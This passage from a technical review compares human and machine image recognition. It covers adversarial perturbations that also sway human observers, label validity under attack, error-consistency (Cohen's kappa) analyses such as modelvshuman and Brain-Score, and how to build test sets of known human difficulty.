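| MVT of 10 s | 27.0% | 13.5% | 6.8% | 15.2% | 0.56 |

The area for the easy images is three times as large, although the attack is equally damaging to both groups in relative terms. The last column removes the difference. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, proposed this correction:

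R = [1 / (A(0) · E)] ∫ A(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to E,

where A(ε) is accuracy under an attack of strength ε and E is the strongest attack. They needed it to compare networks that recognised handwritten digits with about 99% accuracy and networks that recognised objects with about 80%. The abstract of the viewing-time study does not mention such a correction.

The corrected area is closely related to the measure in the 2023 study. Suppose the model classifies each image i correctly until ε reaches a threshold εᵢ, and incorrectly from then on. The area under the accuracy curve is then the average of these thresholds, with thresholds above E counted as E and images that were wrong from the start counted as zero. Dividing by the starting accuracy gives the average threshold for the images the model initially got right. Since Mayo and colleagues analysed only correctly classified images in 2023, lower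 starting accuracy can't explain their result. Low confidence still could, because a model can classify an image correctly with little confidence.

The finding that defences help easy images more also depends on the scale. If a defence doubles every threshold, the easy image from the earlier example goes from 0.5 to 1.0 and the hard one from 0.1 to 0.2. The easy image gains five times as much in absolute terms, but the same in relative terms. A test at a single attack strength could favour either image, because the defence changes the outcome only for the easy image at ε = 0.7 and only for the hard one at ε = 0.15. A study that compares defences by difficulty should therefore show the whole curve for each group and report the relative change in thresholds.

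Other researchers have looked for images that are inherently easy or hard to attack. *OTI* (2026) proposes a measure of an image's "attackability" that doesn't require a model. *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* reports that images that withstand small perturbations are more likely to regain their correct label under a defence, which fits the finding about easy images. But it defines "easy" images as those on which several networks agree, and people might not find the same images easy.

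Vulnerability also depends on the task. Kunhardt and colleagues blended digits with photographs of objects in equal parts, then trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object. The digit networks were generally more robust, even though both groups saw the same kind of image. An image's difficulty score, measured while people do one task, may therefore not predict how vulnerable a model is when it does another.

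### Do attacks made for models affect people?

Adversarial perturbations have little effect on people in some experiments and a very large effect in others. The size of the effect depends on how long people see the image, how large the perturbation is and which network the researchers used to make it.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people adversarial images only briefly. They added a layer to some of their ten networks that blurs images roughly as the eye does, then made perturbations that fooled all ten at once. Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 ms, followed by ten high-contrast masks of 20 ms each, and chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 of the 255 brightness levels, which is visible, but someone with time to look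 can still recognise the animal.

Any noise might make a briefly shown image harder to recognise, so the researchers also tested each perturbation flipped upside down before it was added to the image. Flipping keeps the amount and texture of the noise but breaks its match with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers of two networks that had not been used to make the attack. People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. This was true of 22 of 35 people for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage.

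Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe an experiment with the same design and numbers of people. They report that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points. By comparison, attacks in the 2018 study succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on the two networks not used to make them.

In another condition, neither answer was correct. People might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted animal more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than hide the object. The bias was significant when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

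Elsayed and colleagues concluded that people with unlimited time are generally not fooled, and suggested that feedback in the brain may protect them. This would link adversarial robustness to the extra processing that hard images seem to need. However, Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat and dog task on 50 people without a time limit, and error rates were 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the control. Extra time may not remove the effect completely, though Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that perturbations this large may cover parts of the animal that people need to see.

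The main experiments of Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 brightness levels, and gave people unlimited viewing time. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, such as an omelette perturbed towards "cat" and the same omelette perturbed towards "truck". They chose which version looked more like a cat on some trials, and which looked more like a truck on others. Because the correct choice changed with the question, people could not succeed just by picking the more distorted image.

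With a change of 2 levels, people chose the version that the attack predicted 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The human bias was reliable and grew as the perturbations got larger, but people rarely misidentified an individual perturbed image even at 16 levels. The experiment shows that people can pick up some of the same information as the networks, but not that small attacks make people misrecognise objects.

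Forced choices can also exaggerate the agreement between people and models. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could anticipate machines' labels for many kinds of adversarial image, including patterns resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputed this and attributed much of the agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When its experiments controlled for the choice of images and answer options, agreement fell to near chance. Many of those images were not slightly altered photographs, so the dispute bears more on task design than on the size of the effects described above.

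### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a far larger effect by attacking a different kind of network. They made perturbations with an ordinary ResNet-50 and adversarially trained versions of it. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 119 people saw each image for 200 ms with no mask, then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or insect.

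The researchers limited the perturbations by their ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. At a limit of 30, perturbations from one of the adversarially trained networks stopped people from reporting the original category about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular wrong category, people chose it about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had little effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 ms made little difference, whereas longer viewing seemed to protect people in the 2018 study.

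An ℓ2 limit of 30 allows a root-mean-square change of about 20 brightness levels per pixel value, even though the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is 130. Robustness tests commonly limit attacks to changing each value by at most 8 levels, which keeps the ℓ2 norm to about 12 or less on an image of this size. The 90% figure therefore doesn't apply to attacks within the 8-level limit.

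| Study | Viewing conditions | Size of change, in levels out of 255 | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 63–71 ms, then masks | Up to 32 in the main task | More errors than with flipped noise |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | No time limit, two versions side by side | Up to 2–16 | 52% chose the predicted version at 2 levels |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 200 ms, no mask | About 20 on average | About 90% of reports no longer named the original category |

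The viewing-time test is worth repeating on an adversarially trained network because the size of the effect depends so much on the network. Mayo and colleagues measured ε on an ordinary ResNet-50, and people mostly ignore perturbations made using networks of that kind. An adversarially trained network might show a closer relationship between ε and MVT, and might even help researchers predict which images people find hard. It still wouldn't fully replace human measurements, because people needed perturbations about twice as large as adversarially trained networks did before their answers changed to the same extent.

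Making networks more robust also doesn't automatically make them rely on the same features as people. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the location of each perturbation with maps of the parts people find useful for recognising the object, such as an animal's face. More accurate networks needed larger perturbations (ρ = 0.70), but the perturbations matched the maps less well (ρ = −0.53). Successful attacks on the most accurate networks therefore tended to change parts of the image that matter less to people.

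Input size could affect the first correlation, because the same change per pixel gives a larger ℓ2 norm on a larger image, and the most accurate network used larger images than many others. But the result was almost the same (ρ = 0.72) when Linsley and colleagues limited the largest change to any pixel value, a measure that doesn't depend on image size. The comparison with human maps is less direct evidence about perception, because it measures where an attack changes the image, and an attack could alter a monkey's face without making it look like anything else.

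Linsley and colleagues also trained some networks to use the features in the human maps. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a lower perturbation tolerance than an adversarially trained version (14.69 compared with 23.95), but was 14% more accurate on ImageNet. Successful attacks on the networks trained with human maps also matched those maps better than attacks on any of the other networks.

More recent work also distinguishes robustness from similarity to people. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2026), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, report that a model's average score on tests of similarity to human and brain responses explained only 6% of the variation in robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which includes an online experiment with people, argues that robust models do not necessarily categorize images as people do. A model's resistance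 to attack is therefore poor evidence that the images people find hard are also hard for the model.

### When an attack changes the right answer

A standard robustness test assumes that an attack does not change an image's correct label. If the perturbation makes people see a picture of a horse as a dog, the test still counts "horse" as correct and "dog" as an error.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked how often this happens. They trained a network that correctly classified 93.68% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy fell to 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images the network misclassified, and the three people also labelled the clean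 versions.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (28%) were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. The rest were ambiguous. Leaving out the invalid images raised the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The network had misclassified 632 images without an attack, so the 2,629 errors include some that the attack did not cause. Poor image quality alone can't explain the invalid labels, though, because people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions. There were few raters and they knew the purpose of the study, so a replication should use outside participants who don't know which images have been attacked.

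Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that people would get 90.46% of all the attacked images right. This assumes that people could recognise all 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly, which the researchers did not check. The attacks also targeted the network, so the estimate doesn't measure how robust people are. An attack designed for people might lower their accuracy much more.

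*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), a smaller report, raised the same concern about a different defence. It says that successful attacks within the limit of 8 levels "not infrequently" changed what people saw too. It gives no rate, so it supports the finding that such images exist but not the figure of 28%.

Excluding invalid images only when the model got them wrong can raise its score but never lower it. A fair check must also include images on which the attack failed, because the model may have kept the original label on an image that people would now label differently. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies an extreme version of this error, in which a large perturbation leaves the model's answer unchanged. The table shows how to score each case.

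| What people see after the attack | Model's answer | Standard score | Score against people's current label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original object | Original label | Correct | Correct |
| The original object | Another label | Wrong | Wrong |
| A different object | The label people now give | Wrong | Correct |
| A different object | Original label | Correct | Wrong |
| Nothing clear | Any label | Correct or wrong | Leave out and report the number |

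In Bartoldson and colleagues' results, about 284 images belong in the third row and 443 in the last. If people still saw the original object in every image the network got right, the revised score would be (7,371 + 284) / (10,000 − 443), or 80.1%. Any images in the fourth row would lower this score.

The people who check these labels need enough time to look, because after a brief flash they may mislabel an object that the attack left intact. Asking whether an image looks altered is a different test, since someone can notice the noise in a photograph and still see a cat. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked 330 people whether images looked altered after changes of 1 to 8 levels. Labels matter even more for attacks that have no fixed ε, and *SCOOTER* (2025) offers a framework for having people evaluate them.

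Invalid labels could also distort the relationship between human difficulty and vulnerability. People are probably closer to changing their minds about a half-hidden chair than about a clear one, so the same perturbation may invalidate the labels of more hard images than easy ones. Suppose a model classifies 60% of validly labeled attacked images correctly at every level of difficulty, but the attack invalidates the labels of 5% of the easy images and 20% of the hard ones. If the model is marked wrong on every image with an invalid label, it scores 57% on the easy images and 48% on the hard ones, a nine-point gap even though it is equally robust on both.

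A study can check for this by having people relabel a random sample of attacked images from each difficulty group, including images where the attack failed. With 500 images in a group, an invalid rate of about 7% would have a margin of error of roughly two percentage points.

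## Comparing human and model errors image by image

A person and a model that each get 300 of 400 images right are both 75% accurate, whether they miss the same 100 images or have no errors in common. If they miss the same images, testing people can show where the model will fail. If their errors don't overlap, the person recognised every image the model missed, so the person's errors don't show where the model will fail. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by testing both on the same images.

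### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. It adapts Cohen's κ, an older statistic for agreement between raters, and uses only whether each response was right or wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated. For accuracies p₁ and p₂,

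expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

A κ of 1 means the observers succeed and fail on exactly the same images. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance, and a negative κ means each tends to succeed where the other fails. The table shows two observers who are both right on 300 of 400 images.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 255 | 45 |
| A wrong | 45 | 55 |

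The human and the model agree on 310 of the 400 images, or 77.5%. Each classifies 75% of the images correctly, so if their errors were independent, they would be expected to agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. Cohen's κ is therefore (0.775 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.40. They share 55 errors, compared with about 25 expected by chance.

Without this correction, agreement can look misleadingly high. Two observers who are each 95% accurate agree on 90% of images even if they never miss the same one.

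For a model and a group of people, κ has a direct link to human difficulty. As *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows, it can be written as

κ = 2 Cov(m, h) / (1 − expected agreement),

where m is 1 for an image the model gets right and 0 for one it gets wrong, and h is the share of people who get that image right. The covariance is positive if the model tends to fail on the images that more people miss. So κ measures how closely a model's errors follow human difficulty, with difficulty defined by how many people make a mistake.

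### How unequal accuracy limits κ

Suppose that one observer is 75% accurate and the other 95%. On 400 images they make 100 and 20 errors. They agree most if all 20 errors fall among the 100, but even then they disagree on 80 images, so observed agreement is at most 80%. Expected agreement is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 72.5%, which gives

κ ≤ (0.80 − 0.725) / (1 − 0.725) = 0.27.

A κ of 0.25 would be nearly the maximum for this pair, but only a quarter of the maximum for two equally accurate observers. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's κ with people must approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. If only one observer makes errors, κ is exactly 0, and if neither does, it is undefined.

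*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ using a model in which one observer copies the other's result, right or wrong, on a random share of images and responds independently to the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals the share copied. The pair in the table would therefore have a κ of 0.40 if one had copied the other's result on 40% of the images.

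When two observers differ in accuracy, the share of copied responses implied by κ depends on which observer copies. For observers with accuracies of 75% and 95%, a κ of 0.27 could mean that the better one copied 20% of the responses and got the rest right, or that the weaker one copied 79% and got the rest wrong. Klein and colleagues show that if people get half of the images right, a model's κ equals the share of human responses it copies, whatever its own accuracy. However, κ would still have a low limit for a very accurate model, such as 0.10 for a model that is 95% accurate.

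### What modelvshuman found

In the 2020 study, Geirhos and colleagues compared people and networks on 1,280 "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50.

They also tested CORnet-S, a recurrent network whose developers called it the best current model of the primate ventral stream. Its κ with people was 0.066, slightly below that of ResNet-50 and of the much older AlexNet (0.080), while its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711. CORnet-S reproduces the time monkeys' brains take to solve each image (the object solution time), but this did not make its errors more like people's than those of the two feedforward networks.

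Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 kinds of altered image in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They released the data and code as a benchmark called modelvshuman. Five of its image sets each use a single alteration, such as sketches or silhouettes. Most of the other twelve vary a distortion, such as noise, blur or contrast, over several levels.

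Ninety people completed 85,120 trials in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 200 ms, followed by a mask, and chose one of 16 categories. In each set, four to ten people saw the same images. The researchers had to collect new responses because the 2018 study of degraded images had shown different images to different people. Those earlier responses are enough to compare accuracies but not to compute κ between people.

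They computed κ for each person and model within each condition, such as one level of noise, then averaged the values. They left out conditions where people's average accuracy was below 20%, because comparing a model's errors with guesses would mean little.

People agreed with one another much more than with any model. Klein and colleagues put the difference at roughly 0.2. The table gives results for some of the models.

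| Model | Training images | Accuracy on altered images | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.2 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| BiT-M ResNet-50x1 | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.240 |
| SWSL ResNet-50 | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

Across all 52 models, a larger training set was associated with higher κ, and a regression that also included network type and training method accounted for about half of the variance in κ. Individual models don't follow the trend closely. ResNet-50 gained 12 points of accuracy when trained with SWSL on 940 million images, but its κ hardly changed. Noisy Student was more accurate than people overall but had nearly the same κ as AlexNet.

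Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out why CLIP had the highest κ. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images relabeled by CLIP, but this did not help much. A CLIP model built on ResNet-50 did poorly on most altered images, so training on images and text was not enough by itself. They concluded that the combination of CLIP's training method and transformer design mattered.

The results differed between image sets, which the overall averages don't show. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images, κ correlated very strongly with accuracy. CLIP and SWSL agreed more with people than with standard models on sketches. On the other twelve sets, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

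Differences in accuracy limit how high κ can be, which may explain part of this split. People were more accurate than most models on the five sets, so a model that improved came closer to the human level, and its maximum κ rose. On the other twelve, the best models were already more accurate than people, so further improvement lowered the maximum. The same limit affects the human-machine gap, since two people usually have similar accuracies while a person and a model may not. Klein and colleagues found that in many conditions this mismatch made the maximum κ very small.

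Adversarially trained networks show that κ can also rise without any gain in accuracy. Among five versions of ResNet-50, κ increased from 0.178 with no adversarial training to 0.240 with the strongest, while accuracy on altered images fell from 54.5% to 50.1%.

Models also made much the same errors as one another, and this similarity seems to depend more on their training data than on their design. On edge drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which differ in design but were both trained on ImageNet, had a κ of 0.68. Two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ordinary ImageNet and one on images repainted in the style of artworks, had a κ of only 0.10. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts, features that predict the label in that dataset but not elsewhere.

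### Uncertainty in κ

A model's κ would change somewhat if researchers tested the model on other images of the same kind, and a bootstrap interval estimates by how much. Researchers draw 400 images at random from the 400 they tested, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute κ on the drawn images, repeat the process thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

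In simulations, Klein and colleagues found that this interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, roughly the size of the gap between people and models. For the pair in the first table, it would run from about 0.30 to 0.50. At 1,000 trials, it would be about 0.13 wide. If both observers were 95% accurate, 400 trials would give an interval about 0.4 wide, because each would make only about 20 errors. When accuracy is near perfect, small samples also bias κ downward, because one observer makes no errors in some of the resamples, which gives a κ of 0.

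They then reanalysed modelvshuman, recomputing every average for each resample. They still found the main result, that people agree with one another more than with models. But every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so many of the differences between models could be due to chance.

The ranking was fairly stable, however. Klein and colleagues compared it with the rankings from 10,000 resamples using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. The average τ was 0.88, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. (The paper gives this share as 88%, which is τ itself.) The ranking is much more reliable for models far apart in it, such as CLIP and AlexNet, than for models next to each other.

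Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is also a cautious way to compare them. All the models responded to the same images, so a favourable sample of images can raise several scores without changing the differences between them. *HumanDec* (2026) therefore compares both models on the same 2,000 resamples and reports an interval for the difference. It resamples people as well as images, which matters for conclusions about people in general. Most modelvshuman image sets had only four observers.

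Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, never above 90%. Although κ is easiest to interpret at 50% accuracy, people who fail half the time may lose motivation. An observer's accuracy depends on the images, so a pilot study can help researchers choose a suitable level of distortion.

### Brain-Score and its rankings

Brain-Score is a public benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the primate brain and primate behaviour. It includes κ from the modelvshuman data, dividing each condition's value by the human-human κ for that condition. A score of 1 means that a model agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. The division also magnifies uncertainty when people agree little. For example, if human-human κ is 0.2, an uncertainty of 0.1 in a model's κ becomes 0.5 in its score.

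Brain-Score does not store models' responses to individual images, so Klein and colleagues simulated them, using the idea of copied responses and a guess at each model's accuracy. A CLIP-trained transformer stayed first, but any of the top ten models could have been second.

This uncertainty may also affect Brain-Score's overall ranking. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) found that behavioural scores account for a disproportionate share of the variance in the benchmark's overall results. Some models also lack scores, perhaps because their developers did not resubmit them when the benchmark added new tests. Wichmann and Geirhos object more generally to ranking models of vision on one scale, since a model can predict responses well and still explain little about how people produce them.

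### Do they give the same wrong answer?

Error consistency treats all wrong answers alike. If a person calls a bear a cat and a model calls it a book, κ counts that as agreement. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, proposed misclassification agreement to capture whether the wrong answers match. They compare it to marking a multiple-choice exam, where two students who keep choosing the same wrong options may share a misunderstanding.

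The measure uses only the images that both observers get wrong. It applies the formula for κ to their labels:

misclassification agreement = (share with the same wrong label − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance).

The chance share is Σ aₖbₖ, where aₖ and bₖ are the proportions of these shared errors that the first and second observers labelled k. Suppose the pair in the first table gave the same wrong label on 33 of their 55 shared errors, or 60%, and the chance share is 20%. Their misclassification agreement is then (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.50.

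Xu and colleagues applied both κ and misclassification agreement to the modelvshuman benchmark. Pairs of observers with high κ but low misclassification agreement came mostly from heavily distorted images, which both observers often got wrong, but for different reasons or because they were guessing. Pairs with low κ but high misclassification agreement were mostly very accurate, so they shared few errors. Agreement was usually highest between two models, lower between two people, and lowest between a person and a model.

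Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10. Their classifiers tended to share wrong labels with one another but not with the human annotators. Classifiers trained on different annotators' labels, or built with different network designs, still agreed more with one another than with people.

Misclassification agreement depends on few images. Even the pair in the example shares only 55 errors in 400 trials, so the measure needs a confidence interval at least as much as κ does. Its chance correction also ignores each image's true category. If two observers call every cat they misclassify a dog and every truck they misclassify a car, they agree perfectly, but their agreement reflects which categories look alike and nothing about individual images. Computing the measure separately for each true category avoids this problem but requires many more errors.

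Neither κ nor misclassification agreement can be computed if two studies used different images or published only confusion matrices (tables of how often each category was mistaken for every other). For these cases, Xu and colleagues propose class-level error similarity, which compares how each observer's errors are distributed across wrong labels.

### Trivial and impossible images

Two models can have a high κ because the test contains many images that every model gets right and some that every model gets wrong. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) showed how much this matters on ImageNet. They trained versions of ResNet-18 that each differed from the original in one respect, such as the order of the training images, the learning rate or the architecture. Whatever they changed, the networks' κ with the original was about 0.7.

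They then compared eleven very different models, including CLIP, a recurrent network and an adversarially trained one. They called 46.0% of the images trivial, because all the models or all but one got them right, and 11.5% impossible, because all or all but one got them wrong. Only the remaining 42.5% were much use for distinguishing the models.

Trivial and impossible images can raise κ. Suppose that two models get all the trivial images right and all the impossible ones wrong, and that each gets 60% of the others right, with unrelated errors. Both are 71.5% accurate. They agree on 79.6% of all images, and the agreement expected by chance is 59.2%, so κ is 0.50 overall, even though it is 0 on the images where the models could differ.

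When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, κ fell close to zero for many pairs of models. The high κ on the full test had hidden large differences between them. Some of the fall comes from the selection itself, because it removed images on which the models agreed. With only two models, removing every such image would leave only disagreements. The effect is weaker with eleven models, and Meding and colleagues point out that any two could still have agreed on the remaining images. A cleaner test would use one group of models to choose the images and another to compute κ.

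Easy images can inflate agreement between people and models in the same way. In the first example, adding 400 images that both observers get right raises κ from 0.40 to 0.49 without changing any of the original responses. Mixing sharp and heavily blurred images also raises κ, because both people and models do worse on the blurred ones. For this reason, modelvshuman computes κ within each condition, and κ values from test sets with different mixes of difficulty are not comparable.

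Meding and colleagues also showed people a trivial and an impossible image side by side and asked which one would be easier for a network. The participants had no experience of machine learning but chose correctly 81.4% of the time. So people's idea of what makes an image hard partly matches what makes it hard for networks, at least at the extremes.

Some of the overlap between the images that people and models find difficult may come from problems with the labels. In a follow-up with eight people, models were 64% accurate on images that showed one clear main category and 37% accurate on those that did not. A photograph of a desk can contain a lamp, a keyboard and a mug, but only one label counts as correct in ImageNet. People can predict that such an image will cause errors even if they find every object in it easy to recognise.

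### Checking a claim that a model errs like people

The accuracies are the first thing to check, because they limit how high κ can be. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) reports κ values of 0.01 and 0.08 between its model and two groups of people, and concludes that the model does not capture human errors. But the model was 96% accurate, which left few errors to compare. The highest possible κ would have been 0.17 if the people were 70% accurate and 0.53 if they were 90% accurate. Without confidence intervals, we can't tell from values this low whether the model errs differently from people or just makes very few errors.

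Claiming that a model is as consistent with people as people are with one another requires a fair human reference. A model can exceed the average human-human κ, although researchers often treat it as a ceiling. Suppose 80% of people recognise each image in one half of a test and 20% recognise each image in the other. Two people then have a κ of 0.36 on average. A model that gets the easier half right and the harder half wrong has a κ of 0.60 with each person, because its responses lack the random variation in an individual's responses.

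*More Accurate, Less Human*, which studied how people and models group shapes, raises this problem for its own ceiling of 0.489, the average κ between two people from a panel of ten. Individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. The study concludes that the models closest to the panel were about as consistent with it as its most typical members, rather than superhumanly consistent. A fairer reference compares each person with all the others, in the same way as the model. On this basis, the best models in *HumanVQA* reached about 0.4 with the human consensus, while a participant reached up to 0.63 with the other participants, depending on the viewing condition. *LAION-C* (2025) reports human-model κ of 0.15 to 0.45 but collected only one human response per image, so it can't provide a human reference.

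General difficulty could explain the agreement, so a paper should report κ separately for each type and level of distortion, or for images of similar human difficulty, as well as for the whole test. If a model matches people only in the pooled results, the agreement may show little more than that both make more errors on blurred images. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) breaks agreement down by difficulty and reports misclassification agreement alongside κ.

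Even a high κ with narrow intervals doesn't show that a model recognises images as people do. Two programs can sort a list by different methods and always produce the same result. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a similar strategy. To predict where a model will fail, it is enough that its errors reliably coincide with human ones, whatever the cause.

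## Building a test set of known human difficulty

To find out how well a model handles hard images, researchers need a test set that contains enough of them. They can build one by measuring how hard a sample of images is for people, then collecting more hard images if the sample has too few.

### The procedure and its cost

1. Draw a few hundred images at random from the dataset, spread evenly over its classes.
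2. Measure each image's minimum viewing time (MVT), or count the wrong answers people give across all exposures.
3. Plot the distribution and count the images at each level of difficulty.
4. Collect more images for the levels that have too few, and measure those as well.
5. Report each model's accuracy separately for each level.

Mayo and colleagues estimate that measuring the difficulty of a sample of images costs hundreds of dollars per dataset. They provide free code that prepares the images, posts the tasks to Mechanical Turk and analyses the answers. Their own study cost $3 per image, and at that rate 300 images would cost about $900 before Mechanical Turk's fees.

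A sample of 300 images is large enough to show the distribution of difficulty but too small to measure accuracy on hard images. If 10% of the sample is hard, the true share is probably between 7% and 13%. But only 30 images in the sample would be hard, and a model's accuracy on them could have a margin of error of 18 percentage points. With 400 hard images, the margin is at most 5 points.

Most images in ImageNet and ObjectNet were at the easy end of the scale. Mayo and colleagues say that slightly under 90% of measured performance comes from easy images, a figure that describes the mix of images in the tests, not how accurate models are. They don't say how many wrong answers make an image hard, so researchers who want a comparable figure have to choose a cutoff and state it.

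Judging by the accuracies in their appendix, about 250 of the 2,356 ImageNet images (11%) and 345 of the 2,415 ObjectNet images (14%) were in the hardest group, with an MVT of 10 seconds. ObjectNet therefore has slightly more very hard images, even though the two distributions look alike. The pilot images from COCO were at least as skewed towards easy ones.

### Why the mix of images matters

A model's overall accuracy is an average weighted by the share of images at each difficulty level:

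overall accuracy = Σ w_d A_d,

where w_d is the share of images with difficulty d and A_d is the model's accuracy on them. The table compares two hypothetical models.

| Model | Easy images | Hard images | Test that is 90% easy | Test that is 50% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 86% | 70% |
| B | 92% | 30% | 85.8% | 61% |

Two models can look equally good on a test of mostly easy images even when one of them, model A, is far better on hard images. If A's accuracy on hard images rose by 20 points, its overall score would rise by only 2 points on a test where 10% of the images are hard, but by 10 points on a balanced test where half are hard.

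Two of the models that Mayo and colleagues tested showed a similar pattern. On all the ObjectNet images, ViT-L/16 scored 78.1% and a large CLIP model built on a ResNet scored 79.4%. ViT-L/16 scored higher on the easiest images (96.6% to 89.7%), while the CLIP model scored higher on the hardest (55.9% to 44.9%).

A balanced test is useful for measuring accuracy on hard images, but its overall score does not predict accuracy in use, because few applications have equal numbers of easy and hard images. If 30% of an application's images are hard, model A, which is 90% accurate on easy images and 50% accurate on hard ones, should score 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78%. Readers can do this calculation for their own application if a benchmark publishes accuracy at each difficulty level. It should also publish the number of images at each level, confidence intervals, and the accuracy of people who did not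 help set the levels.

### How collection filters out hard images

Many datasets lack hard images because of how people check the labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's creators searched the web for a class name, then showed annotators a grid of the results and asked them to select every image containing an object of that class. An image entered the dataset only if a "convincing majority" selected it. Annotators working quickly through a grid are likely to miss a half-hidden or badly lit object, so such images tend to be left out. Mayo and colleagues warn that any quick consensus process is likely to have this bias.

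The same check is poor at catching wrong labels. The annotators saw one proposed label at a time and did not know what the other classes were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and an annotator who is asked whether a photograph shows one breed may well say yes when it shows another. The check can therefore keep a clear photograph labelled with the wrong breed and discard a correctly labelled photograph of a chair in shadow.

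Selection frequency is the share of annotators who select an image. Recht and colleagues used it to choose their easiest candidate images, but it is an imperfect measure of difficulty. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), 40 annotators saw each grid of 48 images. The images that everyone selected clearly showed their class, but some that nobody selected appeared to be mislabelled.

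Dataset builders can keep more hard images by giving annotators plenty of time and the uncropped photograph. They can also use labels that don't come from looking at the image, as in ObjectNet, where the photographers already knew what each object was. Such a label can be right even when the object is impossible to make out, so someone still has to check that people can recognise it.

Fully measuring every candidate is an expensive way to find hard images. If one image in ten is hard, finding 400 means measuring 4,000, which would cost $12,000 at $3 each. It is cheaper to show each candidate to seven people for 250 ms, at about 50 cents per image, and fully measure only those that most of the seven misidentify. If 600 images meet that criterion, the total is about $3,800. Some of the 600 will have been misidentified by chance, so the full measurement needs new viewers and should ignore the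 earlier answers. The hard images should come from every class, because otherwise a low score on them may only mean that the model is bad at a few classes.

### Hard or mislabelled?

Selecting images that people get wrong also selects those with wrong labels. Suppose 2% of the candidates have wrong labels and 10% of the rest are hard. If both kinds pass the selection, the share of wrong labels among the selected images is

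0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 17%.

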